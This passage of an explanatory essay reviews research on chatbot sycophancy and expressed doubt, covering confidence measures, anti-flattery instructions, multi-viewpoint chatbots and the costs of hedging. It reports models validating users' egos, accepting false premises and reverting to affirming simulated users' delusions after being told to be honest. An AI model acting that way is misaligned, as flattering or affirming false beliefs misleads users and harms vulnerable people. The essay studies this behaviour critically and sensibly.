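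A model also has to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) tested software that made a very small language model assert, hedge or decline depending on a measure of confidence. When that measure was the probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer, a randomly chosen right answer was expressed more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one only 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The figure rose to 66 per cent when the software instead asked the model the same question several times and checked whether the answers matched. The test covered only 60 facts and had no human participants, but it shows that a chatbot can express doubt without being any more informative.

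### Telling a chatbot not to agree

Developers can also try to reduce agreement with a written instruction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested this on eight variants of Google's Gemini. A plain instruction not to flatter the user, accept false premises or validate unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures on seven of the eight. The paper suggests that longer procedures gave the models more opportunity to justify agreeing. The models were most prone to validating the user's ego, and the plain instruction reduced the severity of this type of sycophancy by 60.9 per cent.

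The effect of an instruction may fade as a conversation continues. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told models to be honest partway through conversations with simulated users who had delusions. The models objected, then went back to affirming the delusions within a few turns. They could criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreeing replies outweigh a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. If this is right, an instruction should work better at the start of a conversation, before the model has agreed with anything. The experiments were small, and most used a single model.

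Cochinescu tried a fixed rule instead of an instruction. The software kept a high-confidence answer unless a stored document supported the user's correction. It accepted 44 per cent of true corrections to its stored answers, compared with 15 per cent of false ones.

None of these tests measured users' willingness to stay undecided. In the political conversations, a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first lowered people's confidence more often than the default model did, but people liked it less.

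An instruction not to accept false premises also wouldn't be enough in a case like Ruth's. Her suspicion about milk is reasonable, so the chatbot could follow the instruction and still keep listing reasons to blame milk. It would also need an instruction to mention other explanations that fit the evidence.

### Chatbots that present several viewpoints

A chatbot that shows several viewpoints could supply those other explanations. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies of a chatbot called Infobot. It offered summaries of eight articles about climate change, four presenting mainstream science and four alternative views, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. Participants had to read at least four.

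In the first study, with 177 people, those more inclined to believe conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. The second study, with 58 people, found the same among those who believed conspiracy theories about climate change. Shreya Dubey, one of the researchers, thinks showing several perspectives makes a chatbot seem refreshingly balanced, even to people who distrust the mainstream media.

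People who were offered both sides didn't always give them equal attention. In the first study, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but people more inclined to conspiracy beliefs spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. Someone can therefore use a balanced chatbot and still take in mostly one-sided information. The best objection to a claim might be harder to skip if the chatbot put both in the same paragraph.

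The reported results cover trust, reading time and willingness to use the chatbot again, but not whether anyone became less certain or stayed undecided. The closest evidence comes from the conversations about personal conflicts, where users of a neutral chatbot felt less strongly than users of an agreeing one that they had discussed the matter enough.

### Doubt where the evidence is clear

Infobot's balance can also mislead readers, a weakness it shares with the Pyrrhonists' method. Climate scientists agree that climate change is not a hoax, and Dubey warns that placing the two views side by side risks making them seem equal when they are not. A reader who suspended judgement after seeing four articles on each side would be mistaking the chatbot's selection for the state of the evidence.

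Hedging has a similar drawback. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people judged 63.3 per cent of the factual claims correctly before reading the AI's replies, which were always right, and 80.0 per cent afterwards. Hedging made replies less persuasive overall, so on these claims it probably left some people with mistakes that a plain answer would have corrected. People also moved away from the AI's position more often when it hedged. Reading "I'm not sure" could have given someone who already believed a true claim a reason to doubt it.

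A chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful only if they are selective. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If it hedges on the 10 it gets wrong and on 10 others, users who set aside the hedged answers avoid every mistake and lose 10 right answers. If it hedges on all 100, users can ignore the hedges and accept all 10 mistakes, or set aside every answer and lose the 90 right ones.

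The scoring rule penalises this kind of caution too. At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 95 per cent likely to be right loses an expected 0.95 − (0.05 × 3) = 0.8 points by leaving the question blank. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so no single level of caution will suit every question people ask a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit.
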